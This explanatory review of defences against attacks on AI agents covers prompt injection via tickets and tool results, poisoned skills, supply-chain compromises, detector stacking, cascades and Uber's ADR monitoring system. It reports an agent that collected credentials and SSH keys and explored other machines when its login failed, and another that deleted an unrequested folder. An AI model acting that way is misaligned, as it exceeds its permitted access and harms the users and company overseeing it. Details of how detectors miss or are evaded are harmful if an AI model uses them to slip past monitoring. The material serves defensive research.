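Xiang and colleagues tested the system on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes prompt injection and poisoned memory, and on TrustAgent, which covers dangerous mistakes that agents make without an attacker. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

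| Version | TrustAgent: harmful cases missed | TrustAgent: harmless cases flagged | ASB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 21.8% | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| No slow reasoning | 52.1% | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| No practice against new variations | 34.6% | 34.8% | 63.8% |
| No removal of duplicates | 30.8% | 26.1% | 63.8% |

Fast matching alone missed more than half of the harmful cases, so the library can't replace a model's judgement, but it does seem to improve it. In the main ASB test, GPT-4o-mini was 83.1% accurate with ALRPHFS and 71.4% accurate with only instructions and one example. Flagging a fifth of harmless cases would still be far too disruptive for a system that blocks actions automatically.

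### Keeping the logs an investigator will need

Bargury could reconstruct much of the Cline attack because GitHub activity is public. Most companies' agents work in private, so an investigator depends on whatever the company chose to log. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies should treat attacks as a normal part of operation and decide in advance what to record. They divide threats into 14 categories, including prompt injection, data leaks and model theft, and match each route of attack with records that could expose it.

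For injection through a retrieved document, they recommend logging the document's ID, its source, the time of its last update and a hash of the passage. An investigator can then find out which text the model read and whether someone had changed it shortly before. For tool results, they recommend checking whether each field has the expected type and length. A sentence of instructions in a field that should contain only "true" or "false" is a strong warning sign of an attack. They also recommend recording where outside text appears in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end.

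Some of the signals are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for commands in text that should be data, but an ordinary issue title such as "Fix the login page" is also a command. This signal would make a poor alert, though the stored title could still be useful after an attack.

In the Cline case, a good log would have included the agent's full prompt, each command, the exact package it installed and the files it wrote to the cache. A company can't always get all of this information. Trackr.live reports that in the TanStack attack, GitHub's audit log did not record the write to the cache, and the poisoned entry looked like any other in the list.

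A record can also be accurate without revealing the attack. Cline now attaches a signed statement to each npm release, linking it to a specific build and source version. This would expose a release that someone published directly with a stolen token. However, TanStack's compromised releases had valid statements because the attacker had tampered with files inside the genuine build. Cline has separately stopped using the cache in its release jobs, which protects it from that attack.

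### Late, missing and false records

Cline had Khan's report almost four weeks before the attack, and Aikido, a security company, had also published a description of the same dangerous settings. Nobody at Cline acted on this information, which was what they needed to prevent the attack. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the bad release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it was published. OSV's formal record appeared two days later, and Snyk's appeared in April.

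Faster publication can also help attackers. The attacker apparently learned the method from Khan's public tests, while Cline was still ignoring his private report. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing in private copies, but any account detailed enough to produce a good rule will also help some attackers.

Many incidents never reach a shared record. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no standard way of classifying AI incidents and no widely used system for reporting near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Cline attack would probably not qualify under the EU definition because the added program was harmless, although an attacker with the same token could have sent malware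 to the same 4,000 computers.

No single organisation sees every sign of an attack. Cline could examine its own jobs and tokens, npm had the record of the release, and Khan had the anonymous email. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

Recorded attacks are therefore a biased sample. Attacks staged by researchers are often the best described. For example, *EchoLeak* (2025) breaks the attack on Microsoft's Copilot into steps and matches each one with the safeguard it got past. By contrast, the three coding agents hijacked in April 2026 received no CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws, so a search by CVE would not find them. Companies' own records are also selective. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled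 cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity, which leaves out anyone it failed to catch. A count of recorded attacks is a poor guide to how often each kind happens, and quiet thefts are probably the most under-represented.

Attackers can also falsify the evidence. Anyone who searched Cline's issues after the attack might have skipped one titled "user error". Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring data as one route of attack. An attacker could also submit a false report about a legitimate address to a public database that accepts outside submissions, and a company that imported such reports automatically might block the address. Using an AI agent to read the logs adds another risk, because the agent may have to read the same instructions that misled the first one. Bargury, for example, investigated with Raptor, a security tool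 built on Claude Code.

A company can limit the damage by copying logs somewhere its agents cannot change them and by recording who supplied each indicator. It can also test an imported rule on ordinary sessions before letting the rule block anything. This test would reveal a false indicator if employees regularly use the address it names.

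## How are the four kinds of evidence combined into one verdict?

In the Jira case, the four kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and the company still has to decide whether to stop the agent. It can act when any detector raises an alert, act only when several agree, or start with checks that need little computation and send doubtful cases to checks that need more. It can also give all the evidence to a language model and ask for a verdict.

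### Any detector, or all of them

Suppose two detectors each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely.

If either detector can raise the alert, an attack escapes only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so recall rises to 96%. But a harmless session now avoids an alert only if both detectors clear it. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the false-positive rate rises to 9.75%. If both detectors have to agree, recall falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

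The table applies these rates to 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contain an attack. It also includes a vote among three such detectors.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% | 96 | 9,740 |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 64 | 250 |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.725% | 90 | 724 |

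The "either" rule is reasonable when an alert only triggers another check. For automatic blocking, 9,740 false alarms would be too many, so "both" is the safer choice, although it misses more than a third of the attacks. The vote looks better than a single detector on both measures, which is why stacking detectors is attractive.

Real scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. A rule that acts on any single flag would therefore send more than half of these skills to reviewers, while a rule that requires all three would skip nearly all of them. Agreement was even rarer with more scanners. In *Context Matters* (2026), only 33 of 27,111 skills were flagged by all five scanners.

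Requiring detectors to agree makes sense only when they look for the same thing. The ClawHub registry judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, flagged 150 of them. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for excessive permissions and misleading instructions, flagged 14. A rule requiring every detector to agree could therefore have confirmed at most 14 of the 206.

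On ClawHub, a language model, almost always GPT-5.5, gives the final verdict after reading the scanners' results together with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. It doesn't simply count the scanners' votes, and it judged 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged. Koc and colleagues caution that these verdicts are automated, so they can't be used to establish which scanner was right.

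*After the Party* compares ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills and marked those with a concern serious enough for a person to look at, a broader category than malice. Individual scanners found between 22% and 61% of these. The reviewers' results imply that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, so a rule that flags a skill when any scanner does would still have missed many.

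### Shared blind spots

The calculation for two detectors fails if they tend to miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two defences facing the same input. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the chance that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If the detectors' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If ρ is 0.5, 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of attacks evade both detectors in the example instead of 4%, so the "either" rule has a recall of 88%. If ρ is 1, the second detector catches no attacks that the first one misses.

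False alarms can be correlated too. The same formula, with false-positive rates in place of miss rates and ρ again at 0.5, gives the "both" rule a false-positive rate of 2.6%, about ten times the rate for independent errors. A team that expected 250 false alarms would get about 2,600.

How strongly real detectors' errors are correlated depends on how the detectors work. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the actions. They missed 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the Claude models missed 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

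Pairs that combined a DeepSeek model with GPT-5.5 or a Claude model were also correlated, so using models from different companies did not restore independence. Some actions are probably hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra shared misses, depending on how difficulty is measured. The cause of the rest is unknown.

Adding a detector with independent errors helps only if the detector is competent. The rules were not written for cloud services, and they missed 53% of actions involving them. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught no action that a group of three models had missed. A detector's own recall does not reliably show how much it will add to a combination of detectors, so a company has to measure the whole combination.

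It also has to decide how to count requests for human review. GPT-5.5 asked for review in 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person is available to handle these requests and 9.8% if nobody is.

Yang's result may not hold everywhere. On another team's collection of dangerous shell scripts, every detector missed most cases. The rules and models also overlapped much more than before, though still less than the models did with one another. The tests included no attacker who could tailor an action to evade the whole stack.

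### Cascades

A cascade runs the fastest check first and uses slower ones only for cases that remain undecided. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection in images, in which a fast first stage rejected most of the negative examples. Uber's detector for its employees' agents also works in two tiers.

The saving is easy to calculate. If the three stages cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ per case, a share *p*₂ of cases reaches the second stage, and a share *p*₃ of those reaches the third, the average cost is

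*C* = *c*₁ + *p*₂(*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃)

For SkillSieve, Hou and Yang's scanner, the first-stage cost *c*₁ is almost zero. The 14% of skills that go further cost about $0.04 each, so the average cost is $0.006 per skill.

The effect on accuracy depends on which decisions a stage can make alone. SkillSieve's first stage can release a skill but cannot declare it malicious, so the scanner catches a malicious skill only if every stage finds it suspicious. This is the "all agree" rule with fewer skills to check at the later stages, and it requires very high recall from the first stage. If the first stage can block but cannot release, the cascade works like the "any" rule. The first stage then needs high precision, because no later stage can correct its false alarms.

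The last stage needs a rule for ties and split votes. When SkillSieve's jury of three models still splits two to one in favour of "safe" after a second vote, the scanner holds the skill and sends it to a person. This happened with 4 of the 83 skills that reached the jury, including a malicious one that a simple majority vote would have released.

### MCP-Guard

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, August 2025) describes a cascade for traffic between agents and MCP servers, whose first stage can block but cannot release. It has three stages:

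1. Seven sets of text patterns look for obvious attacks, such as database commands, paths to password files and phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions. A match ends the check and blocks the text. This takes about 2 milliseconds.
2. A neural classifier estimates the probability that the remaining text is malicious. Xing and colleagues started from E5, a model that turns text into vectors, and trained it further on examples from their own benchmark.
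3. A language model reads the text without seeing the earlier results and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it is unsure, MCP-Guard compares the classifier's probability with a threshold, for example 0.45.

Xing and colleagues began with broader keywords in the first stage, which caught more attacks but also blocked many harmless tools. They narrowed the keywords because later stages can catch an attack the first stage misses but can't reverse a block.

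They tested the system on a fifth of a dataset containing 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions. The table includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*. F1 equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either is low.

| Stages in use | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 97.7% | 38.9% | 0.56 | 2 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 96.0% | 94.0% | 0.95 | 49 ms |
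| All three, with GPT-4o-mini | 91.5% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 506 ms |
| All three, average of eight models | 81.8% | 98.5% | 0.89 | 456 ms |

Most of the detection performance comes from the classifier. Xing and colleagues added the language model to reduce false positives, but all eight models they tried lowered precision and raised recall. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B improved F1, both slightly. With GPT-4o-mini, the percentages work out to 24 more attacks caught and 23 more false alarms in a test of about 1,050 cases.

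The results suggest that the third stage mostly adds alarms to the earlier ones. TinyLlama, a very small model, caught only 14% of attacks alone, but adding it as the third stage raised the cascade's recall from 94% to 97%. If it had often overruled the classifier, recall would have fallen. The third stage may still be worthwhile for a company that fears a missed attack far more than a blocked tool, but it takes about ten times as long.

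These scores probably overstate how well the classifier performs, because its training and test examples came from the same benchmark. All three stages also analyze the same text, without the user's request or a record of what the agent did, so they are likely to miss the same attacks as any other detector that works from text alone.

### Errors that do not look doubtful

A cascade that passes on only doubtful cases can also fail when its lightweight detector is confidently wrong. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested three lightweight detectors on 47,611 texts. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks at its default threshold. The average attack probability it assigned to those it missed was 1.1%, so most of them would not have looked doubtful.

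Lan and colleagues then sent the most uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. For the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to send about 92% of cases with each of the three detectors, including Jev, a commercial model trained to give reliable probabilities. With Prompt Guard as the detector, the average check took 3.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 alone, so the cascade saved almost no time.

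It also blocked at least 40% of the harmless texts, mainly because of the reviewer. Lan and colleagues had set GPT-5.5's threshold to miss as few attacks as possible, and at that setting it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in a separate sample.

A common remedy for overconfidence is to rescale a detector's probabilities so that they are less extreme. This made Prompt Guard's probabilities more accurate but did not change how the cases ranked by uncertainty, so the cascade had to send on just as many. The 92% figure comes from a test in which 88% of the texts were attacks and most came from one benchmark, so it could be quite different in ordinary traffic. But the problem would remain wherever the first detector gives new attacks a very low score.

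### Combining facts before the verdict

All these designs combine verdicts, but some attacks are visible only when a detector combines the evidence behind those verdicts. In the Jira case, separate runtime and context detectors might each find nothing wrong, and then the system would raise no alert, whether its rule required a detection from either detector or from both.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues built a system that gives language models several kinds of evidence about a skill and asks them for one verdict. They collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills from three public sources. They developed the system on 560 of these and kept the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 harmless) for the final test.

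They first ran existing scanners on the 140 skills. For the three scanners without a language model, they used the development set to choose how many alerts would count as a malicious verdict.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% | 0.42 |
| YARA | 91% | 82% | 0.72 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% | 0.72 |

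YARA's high recall means little, because it flagged almost everything. It raised an average of 106 alerts on a harmless skill and 60 on a malicious one, so a higher number of alerts did not indicate that a skill was malicious. As a baseline for the F1 scores, a scanner that called all 140 skills malicious would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.73, slightly better than YARA's.

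The new system collects evidence in three steps. It first searches the skill for malware and backdoors using 58,674 rules, including YARA rules. A match here is only a lead for later investigation.

Next, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. It follows safe steps, such as setup checks and trial runs with dummy data. It skips dangerous commands and records each one with the reason for skipping it. Other software records system calls, network traffic and changed files. The system then traces each suspicious statement to its origin, because the agent's remark that it refused to send a password is evidence against the skill only if the skill's own files contain the instruction to send it.

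In the last step, a planner assigns questions to smaller language models, which can search a database of security guidance and reports about earlier malicious skills. An evaluator then compares the findings with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict that cites the evidence. The planner and evaluator both run Qwen3.5 122B. If the case is still unclear after three rounds, the system refers it to a person, which didn't happen for any of the 140 skills.

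All four kinds of evidence are present, although context is limited. Nobody has installed the skill yet, so there is no user request, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's stated purpose for the skill. The database supplies incident evidence, but Truong-Le and colleagues did not test the system without it, so the database's contribution is unknown.

### A score for the sandbox evidence

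The system scores the sandbox evidence from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity. The system multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 0.45 for a vague statement with no clear source, 0.70 for an instruction found in the skill's files, 1.00 for behaviour observed in the sandbox, and 1.15 if several independent records confirm that behaviour. Weak evidence can also score at most 25 or 30 points.

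If *e*ₖ is the strongest pattern's score after these adjustments, the total is

*S* = min(100, *e*ₖ + 0.1 × Σ*e*ᵢ + *B*)

where the sum covers the other patterns and *B* is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for support from independent groups of evidence. For example, suppose the skill's files contain one high-severity and one medium-severity instruction, neither of which the agent carried out. Their scores are 100 × 0.70 = 70 and 70 × 0.70 = 49. With a bonus of 5, the total is 70 + 4.9 + 5 = 79.9.

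The threshold for a malicious result is 35, so either of these patterns would have been enough alone. For well-supported patterns of at least medium severity, the score therefore works much like an "any" rule. The smaller terms matter in weaker cases. For example, two low-severity instructions found in the files score 28 each and have a combined score of 30.8, but a bonus of 5 raises this to 35.8, which crosses the threshold. Truong-Le and colleagues chose these weights by judgement and did not test how other values would change the results.

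### What each source of evidence added

Truong-Le and colleagues measured the value of the evidence by running the same group of models on the test skills four times, changing only what the models received.

| Evidence given to the models | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 72% | 68% | 0.70 | 21 | 26 |
| Contents and static findings | 90% | 35% | 0.50 | 3 | 52 |
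| Contents and sandbox evidence | 93% | 79% | 0.85 | 5 | 17 |
| All three | 93% | 85% | 0.89 | 5 | 12 |

Sandbox evidence made the largest difference, cutting both false alarms and missed attacks. Part of the gain may come from the model in the sandbox rather than from running the skill. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the skill's instructions before trying them, and its refusals help identify the dangerous ones, so the evaluator benefits from a second model's reading of the same text. A fair test of the sandbox would have Claude read the skill without running it and pass its comments to the evaluator.

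Adding static findings to the skill's contents lowered recall from 68% to 35%, which doubled the number of missed attacks. This could not happen with an "any" rule, where adding a detector can never lose an attack that the others caught.

Truong-Le and colleagues do not establish the cause, but it may lie in the rules, which were written for malicious software in general. The only harmful part of a malicious skill may be a sentence in plain English. The rules also match a great deal of harmless code, as YARA's alert counts show. Because the planner uses the matched lines to direct the other models, those models may have mostly examined harmless matches and missed the harmful sentence. The evaluator also has instructions not to treat a sensitive operation as proof of malice, so a list of ambiguous matches could easily lead it to a verdict of "harmless".

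The models probably searched less widely when they were given static findings, since the median investigation took 95 seconds with them and 320 seconds with the skill's contents alone. With sandbox evidence, the median fell to 89 seconds, but recall rose. A narrower search seems to do harm only when the evidence directs the models to the wrong place.

Static findings helped once sandbox evidence was available. The complete system caught five more malicious skills than the version without static findings, missed none that version had caught, and raised no new false alarms. The models may have used the sandbox evidence to decide which static matches to take seriously. However, five skills is a small difference, and if static findings had no real effect, all five changes would still go in the same direction about one time in 16. The system also ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so a second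 run might have changed the totals by as much.

### Five false alarms and forty

Truong-Le and colleagues also compare the complete system with Cisco's scanner and its language model. Each caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner raised 40 false alarms and the new system 5. The comparison was uneven because Cisco's scanner used Qwen3 8B, a small model, while the new system used one about 15 times larger for its main decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in the sandbox. Cisco's scanner might have done much better with a stronger model, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from combining the evidence.

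The new system's false-positive rate of 8% is also imprecise because it was measured on only 60 harmless skills. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. At 8%, the system would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one in a registry where one skill in 100 is malicious. Some labels may also be wrong, because 200 of the 300 harmless skills came from a curated list that the researchers did not check for malice.

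In one of the five false alarms, the model mishandled good evidence. The skill, research-lookup, tells users to install a program by downloading and running a script from the program's vendor, and it sends an API key to the service that needs it. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold. The system's report describes the installation command as harmless in one finding and as remote code execution in another, then gives the skill a final score of 92 and calls it malware. The references did not prevent the wrong verdict, but they let a reviewer find the contradiction.

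A simpler method might have avoided this error. The sandbox score alone would have cleared this skill, and a small statistical model could learn from the development set how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues did not try such methods on the same evidence, so it isn't clear that the group of language models is necessary. The complete system's reasoning alone takes a median of 109 seconds per skill. Even if simpler methods prove less accurate, a registry with tens of thousands of skills would probably use this system only at the end of a cascade, after faster checks.

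## How well does a layered detector work inside a company?

Uber monitors its employees' coding agents with a detection cascade called ADR (agentic AI detection and response). ADR raised no false alarms on a benchmark, but in daily use about half of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false. Li and colleagues described the system in May 2026, after it had been running for more than ten months.

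### From session log to verdict

ADR's sensor reads the agents' session files on each employee's computer every hour, which takes 0.18 seconds on average. Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the documentation for the public version, lists six sources, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The sensor converts their different formats into one kind of record, with the messages in order and each tool call beside its arguments and result. Li and colleagues preferred reading session files to using a gateway, which would have required changes to the agents' programs and missed the packages installed on the machine. But the record shows a script as a single command, a usual weakness of an agent's own log.

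Each session then goes through triage, which GPT-4o performed in the published tests. It looked for injection phrases, requests involving credentials, privilege changes, and risky combinations of ordinary steps. The model is instructed to pass anything doubtful to the next stage, so triage can clear a session but can't declare one malicious.

The remaining sessions go to a reasoning agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests. It can look up the source code of the tools involved, a repository of known attack techniques, and the company's security policies, and it chooses which of these to consult. It might consult all three for a session that writes a file, but only the policies for a simple read. The table shows how this would provide all four kinds of evidence in the Jira ticket case.

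| Evidence | Where ADR gets it | In the ticket case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user's prompt and company policies | The user wanted a summary, and a policy might forbid sending keys outside |
| Static | Tools' source code, server settings and installed packages | The Jira tool only fetches tickets |
| Runtime | Tool calls, results and reasoning in the session log | The agent read a key and made a web request |
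| Incident | The repository of attack techniques | Attackers have hidden instructions in tickets before |

### Generating attacks before they happen

Uber's analysts write some of the guidance in the repository. The rest comes from the Explorer, a system that searches for new attacks offline. One of its agents alters and combines known attacks, and a second runs the new attacks in a sandbox to check whether they work and whether they escape detection. A third turns the most useful ones into guidance for the reasoning agent. This guidance serves as incident evidence, although the incidents happened only in a sandbox.

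The Explorer ranks each attack by the score

*F* = ε × σ × τ^α

where ε measures how far the attack got, σ how natural it looks and τ how much damage it could do. Li and colleagues set α to 1.2, which gives damage extra weight: doubling ε doubles the score, while doubling τ multiplies it by about 2.3. An attack that makes no progress scores zero, however natural it looks.

The highest-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants. The share that survives, multiplied by the number of variants each survivor produces, has to be less than 1. If a fifth survive and each produces four variants, 100 attacks lead to 80, then 64, and so on until the search ends. Li and colleagues call this a guarantee of convergence, but it guarantees only that the search ends, not that it has found the most dangerous attacks. Every variant also descends from a known attack.

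### Twenty-eight attacks out of 42

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench to test the detector on work resembling Uber's. It contains 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless. The tasks average 28.5 tool calls and use 729 tools across 133 MCP servers. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques and include recreations of published attacks, such as Zenity Labs' Jira attack. Some malicious tasks breach company policy without involving an attacker. GPT-4 wrote new harmless tasks by varying existing ones.

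ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms. It caught all five attacks that bypassed security controls and all four that disrupted operations. It caught 13 of 19 that gained initial access or ran malicious code, and 5 of 9 that manipulated data or the agent's reasoning. But it caught only 1 of 5 that abused permissions. These may be hard to detect because the agent uses access it already has, so its log looks like ordinary work.

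All of these figures are imprecise because there were so few attacks. The overall recall of 67% is compatible with a true rate between about 52% and 79%. For permission abuse, where the detector caught one of five attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

Li and colleagues also ran three detectors from other teams: ALRPHFS, which matches actions against a library of risk patterns; GuardAgent, which checks actions against written policies; and Meta's LlamaFirewall. They also tested all four detectors, including their own, on 93 tasks from AgentDojo.

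| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

On ADR-Bench, ADR's F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for ALRPHFS, 0.22 for GuardAgent and 0.18 for LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall flagged 19% of the attacks and 15% of the harmless tasks, so its alerts barely distinguished the two. ADR's lead was much smaller on AgentDojo, which contains only prompt injection. There, ALRPHFS raised as many false alarms as ADR and missed six attacks.

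The comparison favours ADR in several ways. Its developers wrote the benchmark and adapted the other detectors to it. ADR could look up source code and policies prepared for these tasks, and its repository follows the same list of 17 techniques that the developers used to derive the malicious tasks. The scores therefore reflect that information as well as ADR's design.

The version of LlamaFirewall also matters. Li and colleagues describe it as a classifier, Llama Guard 3, combined with simple rules. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, describe it as a text filter paired with AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. They ran AlignmentCheck's prompt alone on a different selection of AgentDojo sessions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of the hijacked sessions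 and 4% of the harmless ones, while the version in Uber's test flagged 38% of the harmless ones. But on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, AlignmentCheck flagged 31% of the harmless cases with the same model.

### What happens when a part is missing

Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing one part at a time and repeating the test on ADR-Bench. The counts in this table are calculated from the recall, precision and F1 scores they report.

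| Version | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 66.7% | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| No triage | 80.5% | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| No source code | 57.1% | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| No threat intelligence | 58.5% | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| No policies | 67.5% | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Three of the recalls seem to be based on fewer than 42 attacks, perhaps because one or two tasks failed to finish. The differences are also small. Without the source code, the detector caught four fewer attacks. If the source code made no difference and the verdicts on four attacks changed by chance, all four would change in the same direction about one time in eight.

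The five new false alarms also suggest that source code helps. Without the code, the reasoning agent has to judge a tool by its name, description and output, so it can mistake an unusual but harmless tool for a dangerous one.

Policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the attacks broke obvious security rules, which a model can recognise without reading a policy. That doesn't explain the results for permission abuse, where policies should be most useful but ADR still missed four attacks out of five. The written policies may not have covered those cases, or triage may have cleared the sessions before they reached the reasoning agent.

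Triage is meant to miss as few attacks as possible, but the system caught five more attacks without it. That loss was larger than the gain from any other part. GPT-4o presumably classified those sessions as clearly harmless, so improving the reasoning agent would not help with them.

None of these versions isolates the Explorer's effect. The version without threat intelligence lacks both the analysts' guidance and the generated guidance, so the value of the generated attacks is unknown. Outsiders can't easily measure it, because Li and colleagues have published the sensor, the benchmark and the detector but not the Explorer.

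### Two cents a session

On ADR-Bench, ADR averaged $0.024 and 18.5 seconds per task. Triage alone settled 40.7% of the tasks, averaging $0.017 and 2.3 seconds each. The rest averaged $0.029 and 29.7 seconds. Without triage, the average for all tasks rose to $0.031 and 28.1 seconds.

The saving is modest because triage sent so many harmless tasks to the reasoning agent. It forwarded about 179 of the 302 tasks, and even if these included all 42 attacks, about 137 were harmless, which is more than half of all the harmless tasks. With that many false alarms, triage would be unusable as a detector by itself, and it still seems to have missed several attacks.

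GuardAgent cost half as much as ADR, and ALRPHFS cost far less, at $0.001 per task. Both took about nine seconds. LlamaFirewall took 94 seconds and cost $0.46 on ADR-Bench, but only 11 seconds and $0.012 on AgentDojo, so a detector's cost and running time can depend heavily on the sessions it analyzes.

At $0.024 each, 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240 and 200,000 would cost $4,800. Uber's actual cost could differ a lot, because its sessions may be longer than the benchmark's and triage may clear a larger share of them.

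### What Uber's analysts found

When the paper appeared, ADR covered over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 sessions a day. Use has grown since then, though the reported figures differ. Li and colleagues list 30,000 machines and over 200,000 sessions a day in their MLSys conference slides. Uber's chief technology officer put the number at over 50,000 in August, according to State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026).

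Analysts reviewed the sessions that ADR flagged and judged 34% to be real problems, 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, and 49% to be false alarms. Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts, so these shares give the precision but not the false-positive rate.

Most of the 17% came from Uber's own security testers. ADR had correctly detected attack techniques but had no data showing that these employees had permission to use them. Li and colleagues conclude that the detector needs information about users' roles.

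The real problems were mostly exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases in which passwords or keys had left the company's network, usually because somebody had shared them by accident. These alerts were useful because the company needed to replace the credentials. But the 34% includes these accidents, so ADR's precision at detecting attackers could be much lower.

The published evidence that ADR detects attackers inside Uber comes from staged attacks. In an internal exercise, a tester added a custom tool to an assistant and told the agent to download and run a script, supposedly to test a sandbox. ADR flagged both the deceptive prompt and the attempt to run the script. Uber also recreated Zenity Labs' Jira attack, and ADR detected the injection, the reading of credentials and the outgoing transfer. This is a good test of whether ADR's parts work together, but the attack was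 already public and ADR-Bench contains a version of it.

In their slides, Li and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production" and recommend no action against it for now. They attribute its rarity to model developers' heavy investment in resisting it. They may well be right, but Uber doesn't know how many attacks ADR misses in real traffic, so a low number of alerts is weak evidence that injections are rare.

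Agents that nobody had attacked also caused trouble. One couldn't log in because a certificate had expired, so it collected credentials, found SSH keys and began exploring other development machines instead of asking the user to log in again. In the log, this looks very much like an intrusion, and a security team would want to stop it whatever the cause. Another agent, told to delete folder "A", also deleted a folder named "A B".

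### Blocking credentials before they leave

ADR's alerts often came too late. The sensor runs once an hour, and by the time an analyst saw an exposed key, the key had already reached an outside company. Analysts also had too many of these alerts to review by hand. Uber therefore added a hook that scans each prompt before Cursor or Claude Code sends it to the model, and blocks the prompt if it seems to contain a secret.

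The hook doesn't use a language model. It matches known formats for keys and measures entropy, or how random a piece of text looks. The usual formula is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. Sixteen identical letters have an entropy of 0 bits per character, and sixteen different characters have 4. Random keys therefore score high, while the string "password" scores only 2.75.

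The hook flagged 212 different strings over hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. State of AI describes this as 206 detected credentials out of 212 found, which a reader could mistake for recall. Nobody has counted the credentials that the hook missed. It would probably miss a weak password in an ordinary sentence, because the password matches no known format and doesn't look random.

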